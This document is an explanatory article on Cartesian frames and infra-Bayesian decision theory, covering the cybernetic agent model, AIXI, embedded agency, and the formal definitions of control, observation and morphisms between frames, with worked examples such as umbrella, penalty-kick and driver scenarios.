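# Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesian decision theory: describing agents, environments and uncertainty

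## Why does the line between agent and environment need a theory?

Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesian decision theory are mathematical frameworks for describing an agent (anything that chooses among options) and the environment in which its choices take effect. Both appeared in 2020 and came from researchers connected with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the theory of safe artificial intelligence. Scott Garrabrant developed Cartesian frames, which describe what an agent could do. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesian decision theory, which concerns what an agent should do when it cannot put exact probabilities on what might happen. Both frameworks grew out of dissatisfaction with an older picture that draws a fixed line between an agent and its environment.

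### The cybernetic agent model

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter gave the older picture its usual formal definition in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) and restated it in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003). He calls it the cybernetic agent model. The agent and environment take turns in numbered cycles. In cycle k, the agent sends out an action yₖ, and the environment returns a perception xₖ, which consists of an observation oₖ and a numerical reward rₖ. The action may depend on everything that has happened so far, and the agent's policy is the rule that fixes an action for every possible history. The environment is also a rule, which maps the history and the latest action to the next perception, either deterministically or probabilistically.

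Hutter models the agent and the environment as Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on tapes. The machines share one tape for actions and one for perceptions, and each has private work tapes that the other cannot read, so the line between agent and environment is as sharp as it could be. Without rewards, the arrangement is symmetrical, and the machines are distinguished only by their labels. Rewards break this symmetry by giving the agent something to maximise. Its total utility over a life of m cycles is r₁ + … + rₘ, and the best policy is the one that makes this sum largest.

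Usually the agent will not know which environment it faces. If it has a probability μ(q) for each candidate environment q, the best policy p is the one with the highest value of

V(p) = Σ μ(q) · V(p, q), summed over all q,

where V(p, q) is the total reward that p collects in q. Hutter's best-known construction, AIXI, keeps this formula and replaces μ with a mixture of all the environments that computer programs could generate, giving more weight to shorter programs. No computer could run AIXI. Hutter offers it as a definition of ideal intelligence, and it has become the usual specimen for people who want to examine what the cybernetic model assumes.

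### Worlds, options and probabilities

The two newer frameworks share some vocabulary, which a penalty kick in football can illustrate. A *possible world* is one complete way things could turn out, at a chosen level of detail. The kick might have only two possible worlds, goal and no goal, or more if we also distinguish where the ball went and which way the keeper dived. A *property* is a set of possible worlds. For example, "the kicker scores" is the set of all worlds in which the kicker scores, and the property holds if the actual world is in that set.

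An *option* is something the agent could choose, such as shooting left. A *policy* is a plan that specifies what to do after every possible observation. For example, the agent's policy might be to shoot to the other side if the keeper leans early, and to shoot right otherwise. Since an agent can choose a policy in advance, a policy can itself be an option.

*Utility* is a number that measures how good a world is according to the agent's preferences. The *expected utility* of an option is the average utility of the worlds it might lead to, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a goal has utility 1 and a miss has utility 0, and the kicker scores exactly when the keeper dives the wrong way. If the keeper dives to the kicker's left with probability 0.7, shooting right has expected utility 0.7 and shooting left has expected utility 0.3.

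Now suppose the kicker has never seen this keeper and can say only that the probability of a dive to the left is between 0.4 and 0.7. This is *Knightian uncertainty*, named after the economist Frank Knight, which means that no single probability distribution is available. The expected utility of shooting right now ranges from 0.4 to 0.7, and that of shooting left from 0.3 to 0.6. Shooting right is better if the true probability is above 0.5, and shooting left is better if it is below, so maximising expected utility is not enough to choose between them without a further rule. The infra-Bayesian rule compares the low ends of the ranges.

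### One match, several agents

When we consider the whole match rather than just the penalty, it becomes unclear what "the agent" refers to. *Subagents of Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020) uses the example of a football team and one of its players. If the agent is the team, the environment consists of the rival team, the referee and so on, and a pass from Ann to her teammate Ben is something the agent does. If the agent is Ben, the same pass comes from the environment, and he observes it. A narrower, "zoomed-in" division is also possible, in which Ben's environment is only the rest of his own team and the outcome he helps settle is how the team plays.

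These descriptions cover the same events on the pitch but differ in which ones count as actions and which as observations. Each has its uses. A rival coach plans against the team as a single agent, while Ben should treat his teammates as part of the environment when he decides whether to run.

*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) gives a similar example of a corporation. It is useful for some purposes to treat the corporation as one agent, and for others to treat as agents its sales and finance departments, or a personal assistant who belongs to the sales department and the corporation but not to finance. Each of these agents can have its own cybernetic model, with its own actions and perceptions. But the cybernetic model has no way to express how these separate models fit together, for instance that the assistant's choices are part of what the corporation does.

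Even for a single speaker, the line between agent and environment can be drawn in more than one place. Garrabrant (2020), in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, asks whether an agent's output is the way it moves its mouth or the words it speaks. In the cybernetic model, the line is an assumption, because it must be drawn before the first cycle can start and nothing in the model determines where.

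### The embedded agency problem

The assumption is harmless for many purposes. A chess program receives moves and returns moves, so its boundary is clear without a theory. Garrabrant grants that the model is often useful, and wants to keep it as an approximation with known limits. The assumption causes problems for agents that are physically part of the world they are trying to affect, as every real agent is.

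Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, introduce the problem with two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees the screen, presses the buttons, and can hold in his head every game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy is inside her game. She has no clean input and output channels, is smaller than the world she reasons about, can examine and alter herself, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her. AIXI is an agent like Alexei. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) agree in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, where they call the original AIXI a "Cartesian dualist", after Descartes's separation of mind from matter, and compare it to a person playing a video game.

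A small problem suggests that Emmy's situation changes how she should reason. An agent may take a $5 note or a $10 note, and it cares only about money. This is trivial for Alexei, because the payoff is a function of his choice. But suppose the agent is part of the world it reasons about, knows its own program, and is therefore certain that it will take the $5. To calculate the expected payoff of taking the $10 by conditional probability, it must divide by the probability that it takes the $10. That probability is zero, so the expected payoff is undefined and the agent cannot compare it with $5.

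Agents that reason by proof do no better. Demski and Garrabrant describe one that searches for proofs about what each choice would bring and acts on what it finds. If the search is long enough, the agent finds a proof that taking the $5 brings $5 and taking the $10 brings nothing, so it takes the $5. Such a proof exists by Löb's theorem, a result about what formal systems can prove about their own proofs. The proof contains no mistake. Its claim about the $10 is true because the agent does not take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false first half is true whatever comes after it.

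A programmer could solve this problem by telling the agent how its payoff depends on its choice, but only because the programmer stands outside the agent's world and has already separated the agent from it, leaving a hole where different agents could go. Demski and Garrabrant consider this separation most of the work, and an agent inside the world has no one to do it on its behalf.

The boundary between agent and environment is harder to draw when an agent has copies. If two robots run the same program and have had the same experiences, whether one of them decides for itself or for both depends on where one draws the boundary around "itself". This case is now practical, since developers can run many instances of one AI model side by side. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, point out that standard reinforcement learning (the training of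 agents by reward) still treats an agent's policy as separate from the world, so an agent cannot use its similarity to the others to predict them.

### An agent smaller than its world

Even if someone gave Emmy the right line between herself and her environment, she would still have to form beliefs about that environment, and the usual account of how to do so also fails.

On the Bayesian account, an agent starts with a list of hypotheses and a probability for each. It then shifts probability towards the hypotheses that predicted the evidence well. Most of the reassuring theorems about this procedure assume *realizability*, meaning that one hypothesis on the list is exactly true. Game theorists describe this condition by saying that the agent's beliefs contain a "grain of truth". Brittany Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* calls the environment *nonrealizable* when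 the agent does not or cannot consider it possible at the start of learning.

An embedded agent seems unable to include an exact model of its world among its hypotheses. Such a model would have to include an exact model of the agent, and so of the model itself. As Demski and Garrabrant put it, "An agent can't fit inside its own head." Kosoy argued on the podcast AXRP (2021) that an agent needs more computing power than any one of its hypotheses does, because it has to work with all of them. A world that contains the agent is at least as complex as the agent, and so too complex to be one of those hypotheses. AIXI is an extreme case because it considers only environments that a program could generate, and no program could generate AIXI's own behaviour.

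Some Bayesian guarantees hold even when none of the agent's hypotheses is true. If an agent initially gives a hypothesis probability 1/8, then the probability it assigns to any run of data is at least 1/8 of what the hypothesis assigns. On a logarithmic score, its predictions can therefore fall behind those of the hypothesis by at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits in total, however long the run. But this bound only compares the agent with the hypotheses on its list. Demski and Garrabrant point out that its estimates of averages can still be arbitrarily bad, its probabilities can fail to match frequencies, and its beliefs can swing back and forth for ever.

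An agent can swing between false hypotheses forever, even in a simple case. Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent considers only two hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 2/3 and that it is 1/3. Each head doubles the odds in favour of the first hypothesis and each tail halves them. Starting from even odds, the odds after any number of tosses are 2 to the power (heads minus tails). With a fair coin, that difference will take arbitrarily large positive and negative values. The agent will therefore keep switching between near certainty in one false hypothesis and near certainty in the other, however much data it sees.

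The coin problem can be fixed by adding the fair coin to the list. Emmy can't fix hers as easily, because a longer list needs a larger agent to handle it, and that larger agent is also part of the world.

The most direct attempt to restore the grain of truth has AIXI predict its own actions as well as its perceptions, as if the same laws generated both. Wyeth and Hutter proved that the resulting predictor can fail even in an environment that repeats each action back as the next perception. Their proof lets an adversary pick the actions, and they do not know whether the agent would ever pick such a sequence itself. They also show that the predictor does learn every deterministic computable environment after a standard rescaling of its probabilities.

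A more thorough repair uses reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions about machines that can consult the same device. An agent with such an oracle can belong to the same class of machines as its own hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues build on this to define agents that predict their own actions along with everything else, and prove that these agents have the grain of truth. The proof assumes unlimited computing power, however, so Kosoy's argument still applies to agents whose computing power is finite.

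### Two programmes

*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* opens a sequence of twelve posts by Garrabrant. He replaces the exchange of actions and perceptions with a set of options for the agent, a set of options for the environment, and the possible world that results from each pair. This lets one define many such frames over the same possible worlds and compare them. The sequence leaves out probability, utility and the question of which option the agent should take.

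Garrabrant and colleagues (2021) present the framework to philosophers as a theory of acts themselves, whereas most formal work on rationality takes a set of acts as given and studies how to evaluate them. The paper covers only a fragment of the framework and leaves the evaluation of acts to existing decision theory.

*Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), by Kosoy and Appel (Diffractor), drops the requirement that a hypothesis describe the whole environment. A hypothesis may state just one property, such as "every other bit is a 0", and leave the rest under Knightian uncertainty. The agent looks for the policy with the best guaranteed result. The sequence doesn't explain where the line between agent and environment comes from, since it begins with an agent whose possible actions and observations are already fixed.

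## What is a Cartesian frame, and what can its agent control or observe?

A Cartesian frame over a set W of possible worlds is a triple C = (A, E, ·), where A is the set of the agent's options, E is the set of the environment's options, and · is a function from A × E to W, which *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* calls the evaluation function. If the agent takes option a and the environment is e, the resulting world is a · e. Mathematicians already knew these objects as Chu spaces. Garrabrant renamed them because he interprets them as descriptions of agency, which draws attention to different mathematical questions.

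When both sets are finite, we can write a frame as a matrix, with a row for each of the agent's options, a column for each environment, and the resulting world in each cell. The penalty kick looks like this if the only worlds are "goal" and "no goal":

| | keeper dives left | keeper dives right |
|---|---|---|
| **shoot left** | no goal | goal |
| **shoot right** | goal | no goal |

A Cartesian frame is the same kind of table as the normal form of a game in game theory, except that its cells contain worlds instead of payoffs. The worlds are not yet ranked from better to worse.

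A column shows what would happen under each option the agent has, so it holds more than a state of the surroundings. Garrabrant therefore suggests thinking of E as the agent's uncertainty about "what the world is as a function of my behavior".

### Options are not actions

Garrabrant avoids calling the elements of A actions or outputs. He describes them as ways the agent can choose to be. The difference shows up in the ultimatum game, which he uses as an illustration. A proposer has 12 units of money and offers the responder either 6 or 3. If the responder accepts, they split the money as proposed, and if the responder refuses, neither gets anything. With the responder as the agent, and with the proposer's payoff written first, the matrix is:

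| | offer of 6 | offer of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **accept either offer** | 6, 6 | 9, 3 |
| **accept only 6** | 6, 6 | 0, 0 |
| **accept only 3** | 0, 0 | 9, 3 |
| **refuse both** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If the offer is 6, a responder who would accept any offer and one who would accept only 6 both accept. They occupy different rows because they would respond differently to an offer of 3. A row therefore specifies how the agent would respond in every environment, while an action is what it does in one of them.

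We could also draw this game as a tree, with the offer at the root and the responder's answers branching from it. Unlike the matrix, the tree shows who moves when and what each player knows at that point. Garrabrant wants to know how much of the tree we could recover from the matrix if we erased the labels on its rows and columns, leaving only the pattern of which pairings lead to the same world. In a Cartesian frame, we have to derive actions, observations and the order of events from this pattern, whereas the cybernetic model specifies them at the start.

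### What the agent can control

Since rows are not actions, a frame has no list of the agent's outputs. Garrabrant instead uses the facts about the world that the agent can force to be true or false. A property S is a set of possible worlds.

- S is *ensurable* if there is an option a such that a · e is in S for every e in E. In the matrix, at least one row lies wholly inside S.
- S is *preventable* if there is an option a such that a · e is outside S for every e in E. At least one row lies wholly outside S.
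- S is *controllable* if it is both ensurable and preventable.

To ensure an outcome, the agent needs a single option that produces it in every environment. For each dive, the kicker has a shot that beats it, but no shot beats both dives, so "the kicker scores" is not ensurable. It is not preventable either, because neither shot is certain to miss. Neither conclusion depends on how likely each dive is.

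If an agent can ensure a property, it can also ensure anything that follows from it. For example, an agent that can ensure that woolly mammoths exist can ensure that mammoths or cave bears exist. This lets Garrabrant avoid deciding whether a speaker's output is the movement of the mouth or the words, since the speaker can ensure facts about both. An agent also keeps its controllable properties when it gains options (rows) or when environments (columns) are ruled out. The rows that already worked still work after a new one is added, and deleting columns leaves each row with fewer cases to cover.

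Garrabrant works through three frames about an umbrella. In the simplest, C₁, the agent cannot see the weather. It either carries an umbrella (u) or does not (n), and there is either rain (r) or sun (s). These combine into four worlds, such as "us", the world with an umbrella and sun.

| C₁ | r | s |
|---|---|---|
| **u** | ur | us |
| **n** | nr | ns |

The agent can ensure {ur, us}, the property of carrying an umbrella, and {nr, ns}, the property of not carrying one, along with every larger set that contains either of them. That makes seven of the sixteen possible properties. It can prevent the same two properties and every smaller subset of either. Only {ur, us} and {nr, ns} are on both lists, so the agent controls only whether it carries an umbrella. It can ensure that it stays dry, {ur, us, ns}, by taking the umbrella, but it doesn't control whether it stays dry, because on a sunny day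 it stays dry whatever it does.

If the agent can see the weather before it decides, it has two more options: to carry the umbrella exactly when it rains (u↔r) or exactly when the sun shines (u↔s). The matrix below is Garrabrant's C₃, which adds to his C₂ a column m for a meteor that hits the earth before the agent is born.

| C₃ | r | s | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| **u** | ur | us | m |
| **n** | nr | ns | m |
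| **u↔r** | ur | ns | m |
| **u↔s** | nr | us | m |

In C₂ the agent controls four properties, including the two it controlled when it couldn't see the weather. The other two are {ur, ns}, in which the agent has an umbrella exactly when it rains, and {nr, us}, in which it has one exactly when it doesn't rain.

The matrix doesn't determine which of the agent's options are basic actions and which are policies built out of them. We could treat u and n as the actions and u↔r and u↔s as the policies, but Garrabrant points out that we could just as well start from u↔r and u↔s. "Always carry an umbrella" (u) is then the complicated policy of matching the rain if it rains and matching the sun if it is sunny.

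In C₃ the agent controls nothing. Every row contains the world m, so an ensurable property must include m and a preventable property must exclude it, and no property can do both. The agent can still ensure {ur, us, m}, which amounts to "if there is no meteor, I carry an umbrella". Garrabrant mentions two ways around the result. One is to count all ensurable properties and all preventable ones as the agent's outputs, instead of only the controllable ones. The other is to assume that there is no meteor, which deletes the column and gives back C₂. Real agents seem to need some assumption of this kind, since any of them might never have existed. If we include that possibility as a column, and it gives the same world in every row, no property is controllable.

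### What the agent can observe

Garrabrant defines observation by what the agent can do with it. An agent observes whether S holds if it can make any choice it likes depend on S. To put this precisely, take two options a₀ and a₁, and let if(S, a₀, a₁) be the set of all options a that meet two conditions for every environment e:

- if a · e is in S, then a · e = a₀ · e;
- if a · e is not in S, then a · e = a₁ · e.

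S is *observable* if, for every pair of options a₀ and a₁, the agent has an option that gives the same result as a₀ in worlds where S holds and the same result as a₁ in worlds where it doesn't.

In C₁, the property that it rains is {ur, nr}. The policy "if it rains, carry an umbrella, otherwise don't" would need a row with entries ur, ns. C₁ has no such row, so rain is not observable. The only observable properties in C₁ are the trivial ones, the empty set (which never holds) and W (which always holds).

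The rows of C₂ contain every combination of a rain-column entry and a sun-column entry, so for any two options, some row matches the first in the rain and the second in the sun. Rain and sun are therefore observable, in addition to the trivial properties.

In C₃ the agent can observe rain, sun, the meteor, and any combination of these. It can observe the meteor even though it does not exist in the world where the meteor hits, because the definition only requires the agent to have the right options. All rows agree in the meteor column, so every option leads to the same outcome there and the conditions hold automatically.

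In his *Alignment Newsletter* summary of Garrabrant's posts, Rohin Shah points out that the criterion is all or nothing, since one missing conditional policy makes a property unobservable. If we delete the option u↔s from C₂, the agent can still carry an umbrella exactly when it rains, so in the ordinary sense it must be able to tell what the weather is. But rain is no longer observable, because the agent cannot choose to carry an umbrella exactly when it is sunny. The criterion is stricter than the ordinary idea of seeing something, which comes in degrees.

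Logical combinations of observable properties are also observable. If S is observable, so is its opposite, since we can swap a₀ and a₁. If S and T are both observable, so is "S or T". Let a₂ be an option that copies a₀ when S holds and a₁ otherwise, and let a₃ be an option that copies a₀ when T holds and a₂ otherwise. Then a₃ copies a₀ whenever S or T holds, and a₁ when neither does. These two results imply that "S and T" is observable too. An agent that can observe the rain and the meteor can therefore observe any logical combination of the two, and the framework has no separate category for raw sense data.

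### Why no property is both controllable and observable

In C₂, the agent controls four properties and observes four others. Garrabrant proves that in any frame where E is not empty, no property is both controllable and observable.

The proof depends on the fact that if S is observable, every column lies wholly inside S or wholly outside it. Suppose this were false for some observable S.

1. There would be an environment e whose column is mixed. Some option a₀ gives a world outside S, and some option a₁ gives a world inside S.
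2. Since S is observable, the agent has an option a that copies a₀ when S holds and a₁ when it doesn't.
3. If a · e is in S, then a · e equals a₀ · e, which is outside S. That is a contradiction.
4. If a · e is not in S, then a · e equals a₁ · e, which is in S. That is also a contradiction.

The world a · e must be either in S or outside it, so no column can be mixed if S is observable. Now suppose S is controllable. Then one row lies wholly inside S and another wholly outside it. Since E is not empty, we can pick an environment e. Its column contains an entry from each of those rows, so it is mixed, and S is not observable.

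The exception for an empty E is a technicality. A matrix with rows but no columns has no cells in which a condition could fail, so every property is both controllable and observable.

Shah compares the impossible option in step 2 to the sentence "this sentence is false". He takes the result to mean that the environment must have all the control over an observable property, though he adds that Garrabrant might not put it that way. The converse does not hold. In C₁, the environment alone determines whether it rains, but the agent still can't observe whether it does because it lacks the necessary option.

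A variation on C₂ that is not in Garrabrant's post illustrates the contradiction. The agent now also has a weather machine, which turns rain into sun and leaves the agent holding an umbrella. This adds a row with us in both columns. The rain column now contains ur, nr and us, so it is mixed, and rain is no longer observable. The contradiction comes from the policy "if it rains, use the machine, otherwise just carry an umbrella". In the rain column, if the resulting world is rainy, the agent used the machine, so the world should be sunny. If the resulting world is sunny, the agent just carried an umbrella, so the world should be rainy.

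A person with such a machine could see rain at nine o'clock and have sunshine by ten, without any paradox. The paradox arises because the worlds in this frame record only one fact about the weather. If they recorded the weather at nine and at ten separately, the machine would affect only the weather at ten, and the agent could observe the weather at nine. Garrabrant sees a hint of time in this, since what an agent observes has to come before what it controls.

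The example also shows that an agent can lose some of its observations when it gains options, although it never loses any control this way. Ruling out environments preserves both its observations and its control.

Something similar holds for properties that are only ensurable. If an agent can both ensure and observe S, then S is inevitable, meaning that every cell of the matrix is in S. Because S is ensurable, some row lies wholly in S, so every column has at least one entry in S. Because S is observable, no column can have entries both inside and outside S, so every column lies wholly in S.

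### All-powerful and powerless agents

Garrabrant illustrates the theorem's extreme cases with two more frames over the same four umbrella worlds. In C₄, the agent has only one option and the environment determines everything, so the matrix is a single row containing the four worlds. In C₅, the agent determines both the umbrella and the weather, and there is only one environment, so the matrix is a single column containing the same four worlds.

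The bystander can't control anything, but all sixteen properties are observable to it. The all-powerful agent controls every property except the two trivial ones, which are also the only ones it can observe. Counting the properties in each frame gives:

| | properties in total | ensurable | controllable | observable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **C₁, cannot see the weather** | 16 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| **C₂, sees the weather** | 16 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
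| **C₃, possible meteor** | 32 | 9 | 0 | 8 |
| **C₄, powerless bystander** | 16 | 1 | 0 | 16 |
| **C₅, all-powerful agent** | 16 | 15 | 14 | 2 |

Garrabrant accepts that this result is counterintuitive. We would expect an agent that can do anything to know everything as well, and we would not expect an agent to observe everything just because it has no choices to make. He explains the result by his definition of "observe", under which an agent can observe S if it can condition its choices on S. An agent with one option meets this requirement trivially, because "if S then a, otherwise a" is simply a. The all-powerful agent fails for the same reason as the agent with the weather machine. Whatever property it tries to condition on, it also has the option of making that property false.

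So an agent's observables are a poor guide to what it knows. The bystander might be a stone, which knows nothing, and the all-powerful agent might know exactly what world it is about to bring about. The definition captures the part of the world that is settled independently of the agent and that the agent can still respond to. It is most useful in C₂, where the agent has real choices and the weather does not depend on them.

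### Coarser worlds

How much an agent can control or observe also depends on how finely we describe the world. Suppose V is a less detailed set of worlds than W, and p maps each world in W to the world in V it belongs to. We can turn any frame over W into a frame over V by applying p to every cell. The rows and columns stay the same, and the new evaluation function is a ⋆ e = p(a · e).

In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, a person can ask for chocolate or not. The available fruit is either oranges or apples, and there may also be chocolate. The detailed worlds are the snacks the person might get: an orange, an apple or chocolate. If the person enjoys either fruit to degree 2 and chocolate to degree 3, we can replace each snack with its number.

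| | only oranges | only apples | oranges and chocolate | apples and chocolate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ask for chocolate** | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| **don't ask** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The coarse frame no longer records which fruit the person gets, and the columns for oranges and apples are now identical. This relates to what the statistician Leonard Savage called the problem of small worlds. People make decisions using a simplified description of their situation, and the best act in that description may not be the best act in a more detailed one.

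Merging worlds can make a property impossible to state. In the matrix for the ultimatum game, worlds are only pairs of payoffs. The world "0, 0" appears in both columns, so no set of worlds corresponds to "the offer was 6". The responder can observe only the trivial properties. An observable property must contain all of a column or none of it, and since the two columns share a world, it must contain both or neither. The responder hears the offer before answering, but these worlds are too coarse to represent this. If they also included the offer and the answer, the matrix would have the same pattern as C₂, and the offer would be observable.

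Other properties survive the merging, because p never merges a world where the property holds with one where it doesn't. *Functors and Coarse Worlds* (2020), the fifth post in Garrabrant's sequence, covers these properties. Such a property is ensurable or controllable in the coarse frame exactly when it is in the detailed one. If it is observable in the detailed frame, it is also observable in the coarse one, because equal worlds stay equal after merging, so an option that copied a₀ and a₁ as required still does. But a property that isn't observable in the detailed frame can become observable when we discard detail.

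The example in the post is an AI that receives a number and must say whether it is prime. It can work out the answer, which uses energy and makes it hot, or it can reply without thinking and stay cool. It can also waste energy for no reason. The first letter of each world records whether the number was prime (P) or not (N), the second whether the reply was accurate (A) or inaccurate (I), and the third whether the AI ended up hot (H) or cool (C). Filled in from this description, the matrix is:

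| | prime | not prime |
|---|---|---|
| **compute, answer correctly** | PAH | NAH |
| **compute, answer incorrectly** | PIH | NIH |
| **don't think, say "prime"** | PAC | NIC |
| **don't think, say "not prime"** | PIC | NAC |
| **waste energy, say "prime"** | PAH | NIH |
| **waste energy, say "not prime"** | PIH | NAH |

At this level of detail, the AI can't observe whether the number is prime. If it could, it would have an option that matches saying "prime" without thinking when the number is prime, and matches saying "not prime" without thinking when it isn't. The row for that option would read PAC, NAC, meaning that the AI gives the right answer every time and stays cool, but the AI has no such option.

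If we delete the third letter, the worlds record only the number and the reply. The four remaining worlds are PA, PI, NA and NI, and the rows contain every combination of an entry from one column with an entry from the other. So whether the number is prime becomes observable, even though neither the AI nor the number has changed.

The explanation is that a conditional policy must lead to the same world as the unconditional one it copies, and whether two worlds are the same depends on what we record about them. An AI that works out an answer differs internally from one that gives it without doing so. If the worlds include that difference, the two policies lead to different worlds, so one doesn't copy the other.

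The failure occurs because the AI can answer without thinking. If we remove the two cool options, the four remaining rows are all hot and contain every combination, so the AI can observe whether the number is prime even in the detailed frame. This suggests that in a complete physical description, an agent that can choose not to look at something could observe very little in Garrabrant's sense, since looking always leaves some trace. Anyone who applies the definition to a real system therefore has to choose a level of description first, and that choice can affect what the agent is able to observe.

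### The assumption of choice

All these definitions presuppose that the agent has options. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* takes several things as basic, including an agent's ability to "freely choose" between options, the ways those options correspond to histories of the world, and a notion of when two histories count as the same.

One could therefore object that the framework assumes what a theory of agency ought to explain. A physical system that starts in a fixed state and obeys deterministic laws has only one history, which fills one cell of the matrix. To fill in the rest, someone has to decide which part of the system is the agent, what else that part could have done, and what would have happened if it had. The agent choosing between $5 and $10 lacked the last of these, which a Cartesian frame supplies by stipulation.

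Shah agrees that a frame cannot be applied directly to deterministic physical laws. On his reading, it models what agency looks like "from the inside". If we have already decided to treat part of the world as making choices, a frame describes that part's point of view. He warns readers not to expect a method for finding agents in a neural network.

He illustrates this with a deliberately unnatural frame whose agent is the earth's atmosphere. The atmosphere "chooses" whether to trap sunlight, and the environment determines whether the ice sheets melt. The world is hot if both happen, cool if neither does, and neutral if only one does.

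| | ice sheets melt | ice sheets don't melt |
|---|---|---|
| **trap sunlight** | hot | neutral |
| **don't trap sunlight** | neutral | cool |

The definitions apply to the atmosphere as well as they do to someone with an umbrella. The atmosphere can ensure that the world is neutral or warmer, it can prevent the world from being hot, and it controls nothing. Shah doesn't think the atmosphere is an agent, but the calculations don't depend on whether it is, so we couldn't use them to find out if we were wrong to treat it as one.

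Decision theory has generally taken the agent's power for granted too. Garrabrant and colleagues cite the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who did so when he defined an act as a proposition "within the agent's power to make true if he pleases". His definition is close to that of an ensurable property. A Cartesian frame at least makes the assumption explicit, as a matrix that others can inspect and dispute.

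The comparison with causal inference is less favourable. One of Garrabrant's models is the work of Judea Pearl, who showed how to infer causal structure from a joint probability distribution, a table of how often different facts occur together. Garrabrant hopes to infer control, observation and time from a frame. But a researcher can estimate a probability distribution by recording what happens, whereas a single decision reveals at most one cell of a frame's matrix. The other cells are claims about what would have happened otherwise. The frame therefore already contains much of the causal information that Pearl's method was meant to discover.

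Garrabrant presents frames as a way of adding a first-person perspective, with choices and uncertainty, to a third-person set of possible worlds. He does not claim to derive choice from physics. Since we can put many frames on the same set of worlds, we don't have to pick one boundary between agent and environment as the true one. He hopes this will separate the features of agency that depend on how we draw that boundary from those that don't. This requires comparing frames, which we do using maps between them called morphisms.

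## When are two frames equivalent, and when is one agent part of another?

A morphism lets the agent of one frame stand in for the agent of another. Rohin Shah calls it an interface. Take two frames over the same set of worlds, C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆). A morphism from C to D is a pair of functions, g from A to B and h from F to E, such that

a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f, for every a in A and every f in F.

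The function g translates options of C's agent into options of D's agent, and h translates environments of D into environments of C. Suppose C's agent chooses a while D's environment is f. We can find the resulting world in D by pairing g(a) with f, or in C by pairing a with h(f). The equation requires both to give the same world.

### The driver's new road

Garrabrant and colleagues use the example of a driver choosing between a seaside road and a highway. The seaside road makes her late in the rain and has a good view only in the sun, while the highway is always fast. Each world in this frame is a number representing how much she likes the outcome.

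| C | rainy | cloudy | sunny |
|---|---|---|---|
| **seaside** | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| **highway** | 5 | 5 | 5 |

She then discovers a country road that is as fast as the highway, has a nice view and doesn't depend on the weather.

| D | rainy | cloudy | sunny |
|---|---|---|---|
| **seaside** | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| **highway** | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **country road** | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Let g send each road in C to the same road in D, and let h send each kind of weather to itself. With two roads and three kinds of weather, there are six equations to check. The equations for the seaside road are 1 = 1, 5 = 5 and 7 = 7, and the three for the highway are all 5 = 5, so (g, h) is a morphism from C to D. The map g doesn't need to send any road to the country road.

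There is no morphism from D to C. Such a morphism would have to translate the country road into the seaside road or the highway, and the equation would then require a 6 in C, which does not contain one.

Shah says that if there is a morphism (g, h) from C to D, then C's agent is in a sense "weaker" than D's, subject to caveats. We can prove this for control. Suppose option a ensures a property S in C. For every environment f of D, the world g(a) ⋆ f equals a · h(f), which is in S, so g(a) ensures S in D. The same argument works for preventing S, so if C's agent can control S, D's agent can too.

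However, D's agent may be stronger only because it faces fewer environments. For example, there is a morphism from C₃, the umbrella frame with the meteor, to C₂, the one without it. The morphism matches the four rows and the two kinds of weather, and h never maps anything to the meteor column. The agent has the same four options in both frames, but it controls something only in C₂. A morphism also need not preserve what the agent can observe. For example, there is a morphism from C₂ to the frame with the added weather machine, whose agent can't observe the rain.

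### What the mathematics of Chu spaces contributes

If one morphism goes from C to D and another from D to a third frame, composing their forward functions and composing their backward functions gives a morphism from C to the third frame. Every frame also has a morphism to itself that changes nothing. Frames and their morphisms therefore form a category.

Mathematicians who study Chu spaces had already worked out much of this category. Garrabrant's *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames*, the second post in his sequence, mostly presents standard facts about Chu spaces and adds an interpretation in terms of agents. Its operations for combining frames therefore come with proofs of the laws they obey. The operations closely resemble those of linear logic, in which a premise is a resource that a proof can use up. The existing proofs support the algebra, but we have to check on examples whether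 a given operation is a good model of two people working together.

### Deleting duplicates

Two different frames can describe the same situation. If they differ only in how we label or order their rows and columns, they are *isomorphic*, meaning that there is a morphism between them in which both g and h are one-to-one correspondences.

Isomorphism is too strict for most purposes, because a frame might contain the same row twice. Garrabrant and colleagues argue that if two options lead to the same world in every environment, they are the same act for the agent. They delete repeated rows and columns until one copy of each remains, and call the result the *biextensional collapse* of the frame. Two frames are *biextensionally equivalent*, written C ≃ D, if their collapses are isomorphic.

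In the coarse frame for the person who may ask for chocolate, where numbers stand for snacks, the two columns without chocolate are identical, and so are the two with it. The collapse has two columns instead of four:

| | fruit only | fruit and chocolate |
|---|---|---|
| **ask for chocolate** | 2 | 3 |
| **don't ask** | 2 | 2 |

Removing duplicate rows or columns doesn't change which properties the agent can ensure, prevent, control or observe, since a copy adds no new case. But what counts as a duplicate depends on the level of description. No two of the four columns were the same until we replaced the snacks with numbers.

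Equivalence can also be tested with morphisms, without deleting anything. Two morphisms from C to D are *homotopic* if the forward function of one and the backward function of the other also make a morphism. C and D are equivalent exactly when there are morphisms in both directions whose round trips are homotopic to the morphism that changes nothing. In effect, a round trip may replace an option, but only with a duplicate.

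### Swapping the agent and the environment

The *dual* of a frame C, written C*, is its transpose. The environments become the rows and the agent's options become the columns, and each pairing still leads to the same world. Transposing twice gives back the original frame. In the umbrella example, the powerless bystander's frame (one row of four worlds) is the dual of the all-powerful agent's frame (one column of the same four worlds).

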